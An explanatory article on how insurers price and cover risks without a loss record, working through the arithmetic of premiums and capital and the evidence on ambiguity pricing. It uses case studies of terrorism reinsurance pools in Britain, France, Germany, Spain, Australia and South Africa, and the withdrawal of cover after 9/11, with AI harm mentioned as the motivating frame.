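# Insuring risks without a loss history: terrorism after 9/11, early cyber cover, and catastrophic AI harm

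## How insurers set a price, and what they do without loss data

In an insurance contract, the insurer takes a payment, called the premium, and promises to cover the buyer's losses from a stated kind of event. For cars, houses and lives, insurers work out the premium from past claims. They can do this for cars because millions of drivers have crashed before, and next year's crashes will probably resemble last year's.

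Some risks have no such record. *Catastrophic Events, Parameter Uncertainty and the Breakdown of Implicit Long-Term Contracting* (Cummins and Lewis, 2002) reports that before September 2001 American insurers treated the probability of a terrorist attack on a private company inside the United States as effectively zero. When insurers began to sell cover against hacking in the late 1990s, they had almost no claims to learn from. Now they are deciding whether to cover harm from advanced AI systems, including catastrophes that have never happened. Terrorism and cyberattacks are the closest precedents. In both cases insurers discovered they were covering losses they had never priced, cut back the cover, and later sold it again on new terms.

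### What goes into a premium

A premium has three parts:

premium = expected loss + expenses + (capital held × cost of capital)

The expected loss is the probability of the event times the loss it would cause. Expenses are salaries, commissions and the cost of handling claims. Capital is the money an insurer's owners put at risk so that the insurer can still pay in a year when claims far exceed premiums. The owners could invest that money elsewhere, so they want a return on it, which policyholders pay for through their premiums.

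The capital an insurer needs for each policy depends on what else it has sold. If each house has a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 fire, the expected loss is $1,000 per house however many houses the insurer covers. But suppose the insurer wants to be able to pay all claims in all but one year in 200. With 100 houses, it expects one fire a year but must be ready for four, so it needs $3,000 per policy on top of expected losses. With 10,000 houses it needs roughly $270 per policy, and with a million about $26. This effect, the law of large numbers, makes ordinary insurance cheap.

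It works only if the fires are independent. Suppose a single event, again with a 1% chance, destroys all the houses or none. The insurer then needs $99,000 per policy, however many it sells. Jaffee, in *Commentary* (2006), reports the economist David Cummins's general result that as the number of policies grows, capital per policy shrinks toward zero for independent risks but not for correlated ones. Jaffee adds that when a risk has a "fat tail", meaning that enormous losses are not much rarer than large ones, an insurer that swaps one such risk for half shares in two of them can end up more exposed.

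Accumulation is the build-up of policies that one event could hit at once, such as those on houses along a hurricane coast or for a thousand firms that run the same software. An insurer with too much accumulation can buy its own insurance, called reinsurance. For catastrophes, the reinsurer normally pays the part of the loss above a set amount. The insurer can also reduce its own cover through limits, which cap what a policy pays; exclusions, which remove a named cause or kind of loss; and deductibles, which leave the first part of each loss with the buyer.

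Buyers know things that insurers don't, and being insured changes how buyers behave. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) discusses underground storage tanks for petroleum and chemicals. The United States had about 1.5 million regulated tanks, and the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a quarter or more were leaking. An owner who suspects a leak has the most reason to buy a policy, and the insurer doesn't know which tanks are leaking. The keenest buyers at any given price are therefore riskier than average, which is called adverse selection. Once insured, the owner has less reason to spend about $1,000 on a test, which is called moral hazard. An insurer can counter adverse selection by inspecting tanks before it sells cover. A deductible saves the insurer money and also counters moral hazard, since the owner still pays for part of any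 leak.

### A billion-dollar loss with unknown odds

Suppose a firm wants cover for one event that would cost $1 billion, and reasonable estimates of its probability run from 0.1% to 2% a year. The expected loss is then between $1 million and $20 million a year. Assume investors want 8% a year on their capital, and ignore expenses. An insurer with nothing else on its books must hold the full $1 billion, which costs $80 million a year. An insurer that spreads its capital over many unrelated risks might hold a tenth of that, which costs $8 million a year.

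| | If the probability is 0.1% | If the probability is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1 million | $20 million |
| Price with $1 billion of capital | $81 million | $100 million |
| Price with $100 million of capital | $9 million | $28 million |

In either row of prices, moving from the lowest probability to the highest adds $19 million. In either column, holding the full billion instead of a tenth adds $72 million. A perfect loss record would therefore change the undiversified insurer's price surprisingly little, because that price rises by less than a quarter across the range of probabilities. The diversified insurer's price triples over the same range, so missing data is most of its problem. A buyer that believes the 0.1% estimate will see $81 million as 81 times its expected loss, and will probably go without cover.

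Eight percent is a round number but not a silly one. In S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurance Sector View 2026* (2026), analysts forecast that reinsurers will earn 10% to 13% on equity in 2027 and expect this to exceed their cost of capital. (A fuller calculation would subtract the interest that idle capital earns and count the premium itself toward the $1 billion. Both would lower the price somewhat.)

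Capital is also plentiful. According to Gallagher Re's *Reinsurance Market Report* (2026), capital dedicated to reinsurance reached $688 billion in mid-2026, and S&P Global Ratings thinks the sector could probably withstand industry losses above $300 billion. But an insurer facing a new kind of risk lacks good grounds for treating it as one bet among many unrelated ones. Past losses would also have helped the insurer judge whether the risk is unrelated to the others it covers.

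### When a risk is insurable

Insurance scholars keep a checklist for whether private insurers can cover a risk at all. The usual one goes back to Berliner, who set out eight criteria in 1982. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, who map which AI losses insurers cover and exclude, compress them to six:

1. Losses happen by chance.
2. The insurer can assess how likely they are and how large.
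3. Losses are independent of one another.
4. The largest possible loss has a bound.
5. There is a premium that both sides can accept.
6. The loss does not come from an intentional act or from moral hazard.

Without a loss record, a risk is not assessable. An acceptable premium usually becomes less likely too, because an insurer that has to guess adds a margin, which the buyer may refuse to pay. The missing record also hides whether losses are independent and how large the worst case could be, though it changes neither. An insurer can cap each loss with a policy limit but may still have no idea how many policies would pay out together. Whether losses happen by chance or by intent is mostly a separate matter, because terrorists and hackers choose their targets however much claims data an insurer has.

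Jaffee doubts that missing data is a fundamental obstacle to insurance, pointing out that insurers covered telecommunications satellites from the first launch. He puts more weight on the cost of capital, on fat-tailed losses, and on managers who would lose their jobs if a catastrophe bankrupted the firm. Jaffee also cites regulators who hold premiums down and customers who underestimate the danger.

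Satellites are a narrower precedent than they look, though, because they failed the checklist on assessability and little else. Kunreuther and colleagues class them as a risk with an unclear probability but a known loss, whereas earthquakes and leaking tanks are unclear on both counts. One failed launch also doesn't cause a thousand other satellites to fail. Terrorism after 2001 was harder to insure, and Cummins and Lewis suspected that doubt about its probability would last longer than it had with hurricanes, because scientific modelling could do less to reduce it. These cases probably mean that insurers can cope with a missing loss record on its own, but struggle when the losses may also be huge and correlated.

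### How professionals price ambiguity

Economists call uncertainty about a probability "ambiguity". Market prices rarely isolate its effect, because few pairs of real policies differ only in how well anyone knows the odds. Researchers have therefore asked insurance professionals to price hypothetical risks.

For *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) wrote to 1,165 members of the Casualty Actuarial Society, and 463 sent back prices. The survey asked them to advise a computer maker on the price of a one-year warranty for a part that cost $100 to repair. Some versions gave a chance of failure that experts agreed on. Others gave the same number as a "best estimate", but said that experts disagreed and warned the actuary not to be confident in it. The versions also differed in whether the parts failed independently or shared a manufacturing flaw, so that either all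 would fail or none would.

When the odds were known and failures were independent, the expected loss averaged 85% of the price actuaries set. The average fell to 56% when only the odds were ambiguous, 60% when only the failures were correlated, and 36% when both conditions applied, which means a price nearly three times the expected loss. Six more actuaries refused to insure at all, and five of them had the version with ambiguous odds and correlated failures.

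The gap was especially wide for a batch of 100,000 computers with a 1% chance that every part would fail. Based on medians from Kunreuther and colleagues, actuaries asked about $1.22 per computer when they knew the odds and about $11 when they didn't, against an expected loss of $1. Only 14 to 22 actuaries priced each version, so the exact ratio isn't very reliable, but they consistently asked for more when they didn't know the odds.

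This behaviour is partly rational. If one expert puts the chance of a loss at 10%, another puts it at 30%, and the insurer trusts them equally, then a single policy carries the same risk as one with a known 20% chance of loss. But across two independent policies, the chance that both lose is 5% (the average of 1% and 9%), compared with 4% under a known 20%, because if the higher estimate is right, it is right for both policies. If the insurer sells ten thousand policies, the share that lose will be near 10% or near 30%, and almost never near 20%. Pooling can't remove this error because every policy shares it, so a missing loss record makes losses correlated for the insurer even when they have no physical connection.

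That gives an insurer a sound reason to charge more for ambiguous risks when failures are independent. When all the parts fail together, the insurer faces a single risk, and standard expected-utility theory predicts no extra charge for ambiguity, but the actuaries added one anyway. Notes that some of them left on the forms show that they started from the expected loss and then, in many cases, raised it by a margin they seem to have chosen by feel. One actuary, who faced an ambiguous 1% chance of a $100,000 loss, multiplied the $1,000 expected loss by 100/70, got $1,429, and rounded up to $1,450.

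A more charitable explanation is the cost of capital. The working paper *Ambiguity and insurance* models an insurer that maximises profit but must keep its chance of ruin acceptable across a range of estimates. In fairly general circumstances, an insurer in this model needs at least as much capital for a more ambiguous book of policies as for a less ambiguous one.

Kunreuther and colleagues also surveyed underwriters, the people who decide whether to sell a policy and at what price. They received 171 questionnaires from 43 insurance companies. The underwriters priced a $1 million loss with a 1% probability, so an expected loss of $10,000. An uncertain loss meant a best estimate of $1 million within a range such as zero to $2 million. These are the premiums that their average answers imply:

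| | Odds and loss known | Odds ambiguous | Loss uncertain | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed peril | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |
| Earthquake | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Underground tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |

The premium for the tank rises by more than 80% even though the expected loss stays the same. Kunreuther and colleagues warn that a firm can charge twice for the same uncertainty, because the actuary may already have added a margin before the underwriter adds another.

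Their survey of reinsurers drew only 123 usable replies from 1,390 questionnaires, so they followed it with interviews, which may be the most useful part of the study. Reinsurers said they would likely still write a policy, perhaps at a higher price, when experts disagreed about the probability or the risk was unfamiliar. They tended to decline at any price when they feared adverse selection, that is, when they suspected they hadn't been told something important or couldn't judge how good their information was.

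A later experiment found smaller effects. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, had 80 American insurance professionals price flood, hurricane and fire cover for 1,000 homes. Two advisers in the scenario either agreed on a 1% chance of damage, agreed on a range from 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one estimating 0.5% and the other 2%. Mean one-year premiums were 25% higher when the advisers agreed on the range than when they agreed on 1%, and 30% higher when they disagreed.

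Those averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because an insurer who didn't mind ambiguity and simply averaged 0.5% and 2% would get 1.25% and also charge 25% more. Cabantous and colleagues tried to correct for this and still found a significant effect, but they set the averaged expected loss at $1,125 when it should be $1,250. Their medians rose by 50% or more, which is harder to explain by averaging. All of these results come from hypothetical questions, with no money at stake. Together they support a markup for ambiguity but don't establish its size.

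### Exclude, reprice, pool, or turn to the state

When insurers in the real market meet a risk they can't price, they have done one of four things, or several at once.

Insurers that lack loss data for a risk can exclude it, reprice it or pool it. Cummins and Lewis note that after September 2001 reinsurers mostly excluded or severely restricted terrorism cover rather than raise its price, which pushed the insurers who depended on them to exclude it too. Insurers repriced after Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Northridge earthquake in 1994, when prices jumped and supply shrank while the industry settled on new estimates. American insurers formed a pool in 1957 to offer liability cover to nuclear power plants. Pools that the buyers run themselves are harder to start, according to Kunreuther and colleagues, because each member tends to believe it is the safest in the group and doesn't want to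 pay for the others.

The last option is to turn to the government. Edward Liddy, then president of the American insurer Allstate, made the industry's case in a 2005 interview that Jaffee quotes. Liddy argued that insurance exists for frequent and fairly cheap events. He said of rare and ruinous ones, "I think that's the role of the federal government."

Kunreuther and colleagues favour splitting losses into layers. The buyer bears the first layer through a deductible, private insurers and pools bear the next, and the government covers losses above a high threshold, such as $10 billion for an earthquake. Much depends on what the government charges. When private insurers avoided insuring underground tanks, American states set up their own funds, with implied premiums about a tenth of what commercial insurers would have charged. Tank owners' only remaining reason to buy a private policy was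 the worry that the state fund might run out of money.

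## War exclusions, the London bombings and the national terrorism pools

In the late 1930s British insurers would not insure buildings against air raids at any price. A raid could flatten thousands of buildings in one night, and the premiums from the surviving ones would not come close to paying for the rest. The Insurance Museum's *War in the 20th century and the impact on the insurance market* dates the change to around 1936, when the Lloyd's insurance market in London and other British insurers stopped covering war damage on land. Hansard (1937), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that by November 1937 an MP was asking whether the government would start its own scheme, since nobody else would offer cover.

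The government didn't want the risk either. According to Hansard (1939), Sir John Simon told the Commons in June 1939 that insuring private property against war damage was impracticable, except for marine risks and essential commodities. But the government did insure private property during the war. Commercial Motor's *The Board of Trade and War Damage* lists separate government schemes for traders' stock, business equipment and household belongings, while a War Damage Commission dealt with buildings.

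Private policies kept their war exclusions. A New Zealand clause from 1941, printed in Papers Past's *Destruction by Enemy*, excluded losses caused by invasion or by "hostilities or warlike operations (whether war be declared or not)". A bomb that a small group planted in peacetime didn't obviously fall under such a clause, and British insurers continued to include terrorism cover as standard in commercial property policies until 1992.

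### Two bombs in the City of London

In the early 1990s the Provisional IRA, which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, bombed several English cities. In April 1992 it bombed the Baltic Exchange, a shipping market in London's financial district. Tom Clementi, now chief executive of the reinsurer Pool Re, calls that attack "the straw that broke the camel's back" in City AM's *Pool Re*. Private insurers withdrew terrorism cover because losses were arriving too fast.

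Insurers couldn't estimate how often the IRA would attack or how much damage it would do. *Government guaranteed insurance against systemic risk* (2022), by the OBR, Britain's fiscal watchdog, says many left the market because of this uncertainty and the potential size of the losses. The government stepped in because it feared the wider economy would suffer if commercial buildings became uninsurable. Lenders, for example, usually require insurance on a building before they will lend against it.

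The industry and the government set up Pool Re in 1993. That April, a second large bomb exploded in Bishopsgate, near the Baltic Exchange. A month later Parliament passed the *Reinsurance (Acts of Terrorism) Act 1993* (1993), which commits public money, without an upper limit, to meet the government's share of terrorism losses in Great Britain. The Act also provides for arrangements that cover events that happened before the reinsurance agreement was made.

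### How Pool Re works

Pool Re reinsures the terrorism cover in commercial property policies. Any insurer with permission to sell such policies in Great Britain can join, and more than 100 have. The members own Pool Re, although the Office for National Statistics classified it as a central government body in 2020 (HM Treasury, *HMT launches review of Pool Reinsurance Limited*).

Joining is voluntary, but members take on duties, which Pool Re (2024) sets out in a guide. A member must quote for terrorism cover, with the same limits as the rest of the policy, whenever an eligible commercial property customer asks, though the customer can decline. The member must pass the terrorism risk on every eligible policy to Pool Re, a duty known as "cede all business". With a few exceptions, customers must buy terrorism cover for all their properties or none, so a company that owns a London skyscraper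 and forty rural warehouses can't cover the skyscraper alone.

Both rules guard against adverse selection. Without them, owners would insure only the properties most likely to be attacked, and insurers would pass Pool Re only the high-risk buildings, such as skyscrapers, and keep safer ones, such as warehouses.

Each member bears the first part of its terrorism losses in a year. This is a deductible, though Pool Re calls it a retention. Pool Re decides on a total for the whole scheme and divides it up by premium:

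member's minimum deductible = scheme total × (member's premium ÷ all members' premiums)

A member that pays 2% of the premiums therefore bears at least 2% of the scheme total. Pool Re can set a higher minimum, and members can choose to bear more in return for a lower premium.

Above the deductibles comes a stack of other money. These are the layers at the end of March 2026, from the annual report of Pool Re (2026), in the order in which they pay:

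| Layer | Size | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Members' deductibles | £0.45 billion | £0.45 billion |
| First part of Pool Re's fund | £0.45 billion | £0.90 billion |
| Catastrophe bond | £0.10 billion | £1.00 billion |
| Private reinsurance | £2.75 billion | £3.75 billion |
| Rest of Pool Re's fund | £6.99 billion | £10.74 billion |
| Pool Re's past payments to the Treasury | £2.37 billion | £13.11 billion |
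| Treasury loan | No limit | No limit |

The fund consists of premiums and investment returns that Pool Re has built up since 1993. Through the catastrophe bond, Pool Re borrows from investors who lose their money if terrorism losses get high enough. Pool Re (2025) priced its £100 million bond of April 2025 at 5.90%. Private reinsurance cost it £52.2 million in 2025–26, or about 1.9% of the £2.75 billion of cover. The bond is probably more expensive mainly because it pays out at a lower level of losses. A £1 billion attack would wipe out the bondholders' money but cost the private reinsurers nothing. Investors in such bonds are also more familiar with hurricane risk than with terrorism risk.

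Pool Re pays the Treasury half of its gross premiums plus a quarter of its annual surplus for the guarantee. In 2025–26 these payments were £131.9 million and £101.2 million, a total of £233.1 million. Members paid Pool Re £266.7 million that year, so the Treasury received 87p for every pound of premium. Pool Re could afford this because its investments made £493.5 million.

The guarantee is also less generous than it sounds because it is a loan. MGAA's *Pool Re*, a page from an insurance trade body, confirms that Pool Re would repay it over time. After an extremely large attack, taxpayers would provide the money and later buyers of terrorism cover would gradually repay it, if there were still enough of them.

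Pool Re can claim on the guarantee only if the Treasury certifies that the event was an act of terrorism, or if a tribunal decides that it was. Under the 1993 Act, the attackers must have acted for, or in connection with, an organisation that uses force or violence to overthrow or influence a government. A bomber with a private grievance and no such connection falls outside the definition. Recent Treasury guidance confirms that one person acting alone can commit an act of terrorism, but they must still have a link to such an organisation. Some limits of the cover remain unclear. Pool Re's 2024 guide excluded bomb hoaxes, but the later guidance accepts that they may be covered.

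Jonathan Gray, Pool Re's chief underwriting officer, warns that once the Treasury has certified an attack, a business without terrorism cover may get nothing from its ordinary insurer, even if the business wasn't the target.

### Following a claim

Suppose a van bomb wrecks an office building and the insurer owes the owner £14.6 million. Pool Re uses a loss of this size in its own examples, for a member with a £7.5 million deductible. The claim would go roughly like this:

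1. The insurer reports the loss to Pool Re, which notifies the Treasury.
2. The Treasury certifies the bombing as an act of terrorism.
3. Within 28 days, Pool Re decides whether the attack was conventional. This matters because members have a separate deductible for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological (NBCR) weapons.
4. A loss adjuster, who assesses damage for a living, values the claim. Because it exceeds £10 million, the Treasury has to approve it.
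5. The insurer pays the owner £14.6 million and recovers £7.1 million from Pool Re.

In the same example, the deductible for unconventional attacks is £5 million, so the insurer would have recovered £9.6 million after a chemical attack. The deductible applies to the year's total losses, so if a second van bomb hit another of the insurer's customers the following month, Pool Re would pay that entire claim.

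The £7.1 million would come from the first part of the fund. If a much bigger attack cost members £5 billion and used up all their deductibles, the members would bear £450 million and the fund would pay the next £450 million. Bondholders would then lose £100 million, private reinsurers would pay £2.75 billion, and the fund would cover the last £1.25 billion, so the Treasury would not need to lend anything. An attack that cost £15 billion would use up all of these sources and require a Treasury loan of about £1.9 billion.

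Nothing close to either has happened. Pool Re has paid £634 million for 13 certified events since 1993, less than two and a half years of its current premium income, and has never drawn on the guarantee. (Elsewhere, Pool Re has counted 17 events and more than £1.25 billion, adjusted for inflation. The adjustment may explain the larger sum, but not the extra events.) The latest certified attack was an arson at a synagogue in north London in March 2026. The attackers burned three ambulances and damaged the building. One insurer reported a claim, which did not exceed its deductible.

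Pool Re has been lucky as well as careful. In 1993 it had almost no fund, and it would have had to borrow most of the cost of a £5 billion attack from the Treasury. The OBR similarly points out that a cyber pool modelled on Pool Re might not get the nearly thirty years that Pool Re had to build up its fund.

### Cover for newer kinds of attack

IRA bombs mostly damaged buildings, and Pool Re began by covering property damage. It now covers property damage from terrorism on an "all risks" basis, including nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, according to its *Building resilience against terrorism risk* (2024).

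In April 2018 Pool Re began covering terrorist attacks with a cyber trigger (Claims Magazine, 2018). If terrorists hack into a factory's controls and start a fire, the scheme covers the fire damage and the interruption to the factory's business. It doesn't cover stolen money or wiped data, which are much of what firms fear from hackers.

Attacks across Europe in 2015 and 2016 had exposed a different gap. Police often close the streets around an attack for days, and shops inside the cordon lose customers even if they are undamaged. Pool Re could pay only for businesses with physical damage (Sheehan, 2018, *Pool Re terror cover to expand as UK Gov changes law*). The *Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019* amended the 1993 Act to allow cover for interruption without damage. Members can now reinsure losses from police closures and, for up to three months, losses from customers who stay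 away from a business within a mile of an attack.

Pool Re made the biggest change to how the scheme works in April 2025. Until then, members paid each quarter according to fixed tariffs based on the location of the insured buildings. Pool Re now reinsures each member's whole portfolio for a year, at a price based on its own model of terrorism risk, and smooths the price to avoid sudden jumps. One aim was to return risk to private insurers. Members' combined deductibles rose from £275 million before the change to £452 million after it, and to £536 million at the April 2026 renewal.

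The other aim was to reach small firms. About 19 in 20 small and medium-sized British businesses have no terrorism cover, and many don't realise that their ordinary policy excludes terrorism. In April 2026 Pool Re began to offer insurers a discount if they include terrorism in standard policies for small firms at little or no extra cost. Insurers will need six to nine months to change their systems, so the effect on take-up isn't known yet.

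### Pools in other countries

French law has required non-life insurance policies to cover terrorism since 1986, according to the insurance broker Satec. This settled the take-up problem long before France had a pool, but it caused difficulty in the autumn of 2001, when most reinsurers excluded terrorism and French insurers still had to cover it. On 10 December the insurers reached a deal with the state, and the pool GAREAT opened on 1 January 2002. AMRAE's *GAREAT Note technique* (2019), a briefing from France's association of corporate risk managers, describes four layers that share the year's total losses, with an unlimited state guarantee above a threshold. GAREAT runs one section for properties insured for €20 million or more and another for those insured for less.

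The state takes part through its own reinsurer, CCR. According to Atlas Magazine's *Caisse Centrale de Réassurance (CCR)* (2026), terrorism cover brought in 4.6% of CCR's €1.878 billion of premiums in 2025, which works out at about €86 million. Nearly all the rest came from natural disaster cover.

National schemes range from Germany's, which is private and voluntary, to Spain's, which is public and compulsory. Extremus, founded by German insurers in 2002, sells terrorism cover to large businesses that want it. Its own capital and private reinsurance pay first, and the federal government guarantees a further layer up to a cap. It has not yet faced a catastrophic loss. Spain's Consorcio collects a compulsory surcharge on property policies and insures terrorism alongside floods and earthquakes. It pays claims itself, backed by an unlimited state guarantee, and compensated victims of the 2004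 Madrid train bombings.

| | Must policyholders have the cover? | Who pays first | What the state provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: Pool Re | No | The insurer | Unlimited loan |
| France: GAREAT | Yes | Insurers, through the pool | Unlimited guarantee above a threshold |
| Germany: Extremus | No | Extremus and its reinsurers | Guarantee up to a cap |
| Spain: Consorcio | Yes | The Consorcio | Unlimited guarantee |
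| Australia: ARPC | In effect, once the government declares an incident | The insurer | A$10 billion guarantee |
| South Africa: Sasria | No | Sasria | Ownership, and a R22 billion rescue after 2021 |

### Australia's three declared incidents

The Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation (ARPC) has run a terrorism pool since July 2003. Insurers can choose whether to join, as Ganesan notes in Asia Insurance Review, but they have a strong reason to do so. Once a minister declares an attack to be a terrorism incident, terrorism exclusions in eligible policies no longer apply, and an insurer outside the pool would have to pay the resulting claims without reinsurance from the pool.

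An Australian declaration therefore has nearly the opposite effect to a British certification. It can give a claim to a café owner who never bought terrorism cover, whereas the same owner in Britain can lose a claim when the Treasury certifies an attack.

Australian governments have declared three terrorist incidents: the siege of the Lindt Café in Sydney in 2014, the attack at Bondi Beach on 14 December 2025, and an attempted bombing in Perth six weeks later. Ministers declared the Bondi attack within two days so that no affected business would lose a legitimate claim to an exclusion, according to the Australian Treasury's *Commonwealth overrules exclusion clauses for Bondi attack insurance claims* (2025). Bolivar's *Brokers face new questions over rarely tested exclusion clause* reports from industry figures that the final cost was A$570,542 across 38 claims, or about A$15,000 each. Insurers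 paid this without drawing on the pool and closed almost 80% of the claims within six months.

The Perth bomb caused no damage or injuries. ARPC's *Perth CBD incident on 26 January 2026 declared under the Terrorism and* (2026) put the expected insured loss at zero.

The legal trigger worked in these incidents, which had little effect on the pools' finances. They also illustrate a trend that Gray describes in Britain, away from large bombs and towards attacks on people. A deadly attack can now lead to a smaller property claim than a hotel kitchen fire. The pools hold billions to cover the destruction of city centres, but recent attacks have mostly killed people rather than damaged property.

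The Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation (ARPC) had A$13.7 billion available for terrorism claims in mid-2025, most of it from the A$10 billion government guarantee, and collected A$413 million in terrorism premiums in the year (ARPC, 2025). Member insurers pay it 16% of the underlying premium for property in the highest-risk postcodes and 2.6% in the lowest. Australia extended the scheme to state-sponsored terrorism in late 2025, according to Insurance Business' *ARPC reshapes terrorism retrocession structure and coverage limit*. This brings the scheme closer to covering the war risks that insurers gave up in the 1930s.

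### South Africa's riots of July 2021

South African insurers set up Sasria in 1979 because they were unwilling to cover riots, strikes and public disorder themselves. The state has owned it outright since a 1998 law, and no other insurer in the country sells this cover.

Before 2021 the insurer looked financially comfortable. According to the Parliamentary Monitoring Group, which reports on South African parliamentary committees, it collected R2.8 billion in premiums and incurred R352 million in claims in the financial year before the riots, a loss ratio of 13%, and held R8.4 billion of equity.

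In July 2021, after the former president Jacob Zuma was jailed, crowds looted and burned shopping centres across KwaZulu-Natal and parts of Gauteng. The Mail & Guardian reported that Sasria's managing director, Cedric Masondo, said the insurer first took the unrest for "one of those riots". Sasria (2021) initially estimated its losses at R15 billion to R20 billion, but Moonstone, a South African financial news service, later put the total at R33.8 billion. The ten days of rioting cost Sasria the equivalent of twelve years of premiums, or four times its equity.

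Unlike terrorism insurers in 1992, Sasria had four decades of experience with the risk it was insuring, but mostly with small riots. An insurer can learn a lot about ordinary years from a loss record but very little about the worst one, at least when the loss distribution has a fat tail and many insured buildings stand in the same few cities. Sasria's accumulation of exposure was extreme because it was the country's only seller of this cover.

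Masondo told FAnews how Sasria would pay its bill, which then stood at R32 billion. It had R10 billion in assets, R6.5 billion from reinsurers so far and about R3.5 billion in annual premiums, which left a gap of R12 billion. The government provided R14.9 billion to cover the gap, part of which was meant to restore the capital that regulators require. State support eventually reached R22 billion.

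Sasria had paid the government R12.8 billion in dividends since 1999. If it had kept that money, it could have covered the gap that the state filled, with nothing left over for the next riot. This is a good argument for the British arrangement, in which the Treasury's past receipts count towards Pool Re's claims before any new public money does.

Within two years Sasria had settled 97% of about 17,500 claims and paid out more than R32 billion, according to Moonstone's *97% of claims settled*. Its reinsurance then became more expensive and it planned to raise its own premiums, according to Kruger in *Sasria still recovering from 2021 riots*. The Citizen's *Sasria still recovering from 2021 unrest, now looking out for climate risks* reports that it has since returned to profit, making R4.5 billion in a recent year.

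### Do the pools crowd out private insurers?

Economists who criticize these schemes worry that they drive away private cover. A government can promise to pay without setting any capital aside, so it can nearly always charge less than a private insurer, as American states did when they insured underground tanks. A pool may also discourage insurers from learning about terrorism risk, because an insurer that passes most of it on has little reason to study it. Pool Re's members can't choose to keep only the risks they understand.

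Pool Re responds that it gives up business when private insurers want it. Its former chief executive Julian Enoizi told Out-Law News that the company exists to provide cover where the commercial market can't meet demand, and that it should withdraw once the market can. He was welcoming private insurers' return to contingency cover, which pays for losses such as those from cancelled events. The doubling of members' deductibles since early 2025 and the private reinsurance Pool Re buys both support this. At the 2025 renewal, 62 reinsurers supported the programme, and a year later Pool Re bought the same £2.75 billion of cover at a risk-adjusted price 14% lower.

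But these figures also support the critics' case. If private reinsurers are competing to sell terrorism cover at falling prices, they could perhaps carry much more than £2.75 billion. Pool Re estimates that, after more than thirty years, it still serves about 90% of Britain's terrorism property market.

Australia is close to a direct example. For 2026, ARPC (2026) bought less private reinsurance than before, A$2 billion above a A$500 million deductible. It gave as its reasons the protection of the government guarantee, market conditions and its view of the risk, so the guarantee was only part of the explanation. Still, a pool that has free or cheap public money above it will sensibly buy less private reinsurance.

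It is therefore plausible that the pools crowd out private reinsurers in the middle layers of cover, where reinsurers already want the business. This is much less plausible in the top layer, because private insurers don't sell unlimited cover for the destruction of a financial district. They also left the British terrorism market in 1992, before Britain had a pool. That doesn't prove they would stay away today if there were no pool. None of these six countries has closed its pool, so this hasn't been tested.

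## September 2001 to November 2002: how terrorism cover was withdrawn

Before September 2001, American businesses that insured their premises usually got terrorism cover at no extra charge. Six weeks after the attacks, GAO, Congress's audit office, testified that such cover was a normal feature of insurance contracts (*Terrorism Insurance*, 2001). Insurers thought the risk so low that they didn't price it separately, according to later GAO testimony (Hillman, *Terrorism Insurance*, 2002).

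Insurers had received some warning. A truck bomb under the World Trade Center in 1993 cost them $510 million, and the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 cost $125 million, according to *September 11, 2001* (Hartwig 2002), an industry economist's review of the first year after the attacks. But only about 0.5% of the world's terrorist attacks between 1991 and 1998 took place in North America, and Cummins and Lewis report that the two bombings were seen as aberrations. American companies paid for terrorism cover on their foreign branches but received it free at home. Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway owns a large reinsurer, later called the free cover "a huge mistake".

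### What the attacks cost insurers

In August 2002 Hartwig estimated that insurers would pay about $40.2 billion, roughly twice the cost of Hurricane Andrew. Liedtke and Courbage (2002), in *Insurance and September 11*, print the breakdown:

| Kind of insurance | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Business interruption | $11.0 billion |
| Liability, other than aviation | $10.0 billion |
| Property, other than the Twin Towers | $6.0 billion |
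| The Twin Towers | $3.5 billion |
| Aviation liability | $3.5 billion |
| Life | $2.7 billion |
| Workers' compensation | $2.0 billion |
| Event cancellation | $1.0 billion |
| Aircraft | $0.5 billion |

These risks normally have little to do with one another, but on 11 September hijackers flew airliners into offices full of people at work, and the attacks led to all nine kinds of claim at once. Many of the dead had life insurance. Their families could also claim workers' compensation, which pays for injuries and deaths on the job, and could sue airlines, airports and property owners. Businesses in the surrounding blocks lost income. Life and workers' compensation insurers had never faced a catastrophe before.

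Insurers also lost money on their investments. Managers at the German insurer Allianz reported in Liedtke and Courbage's collection that its property and casualty companies lost more than €4 billion on investments in the first few days after the attacks, compared with €1.5 billion in claims.

Estimates of liability losses ranged from $5 billion to $20 billion, which accounted for much of the uncertainty in the total. Congress capped the airlines' liability and set up a public fund to compensate victims. The Insurance Information Institute later put insured losses at about $32.5 billion, or $40 billion in 2010 prices.

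The industry survived because it had spread the loss widely. At least 119 insurers worldwide reported a share of it. By July 2002 Hartwig counted only one failure, Taisei, a Japanese reinsurer that had taken on too much aviation risk. Cummins and Lewis later added Reliance, an American insurer that became insolvent sooner than it otherwise would have because its reinsurers slowed their payments after the attacks.

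### War exclusions and the number of attacks

Nearly every property policy excluded war, and the day after the attacks President Bush called them acts of war. Some insurers seem to have considered using the exclusion, but industry leaders announced within weeks that they wouldn't (Brown, Cummins and colleagues, 2004, *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance*). Maurice Greenberg, who ran the insurer AIG, promised that insurers would pay for this attack but warned that the industry had "finite capital".

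Insurers doubted that the war exclusion would survive a court challenge, because they had paid for earlier terrorist attacks and the United States was not formally at war with any country on September 11. The standard wording also excluded undeclared war, which weakened the second reason. But it described warlike action by a military force, and it was hard to call nineteen hijackers with box cutters a military force.

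A dispute over the insurance on the towers themselves lasted much longer. Silverstein Properties had leased them only that summer and had $3.55 billion of cover per occurrence from 22 insurers. The insurers owed at most $3.55 billion if the two crashes counted as one occurrence, or $7.1 billion if they counted as two.

The insurers committed to the cover before its wording was final, according to Lynch in *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11*. Two draft forms were in circulation, one that defined "occurrence" specifically and another that defined it broadly or not at all. Silverstein received $4.55 billion after six years and a series of lawsuits. In 2008 New York's insurance regulator called on insurers to finalise policies agreed in this way within 90 days.

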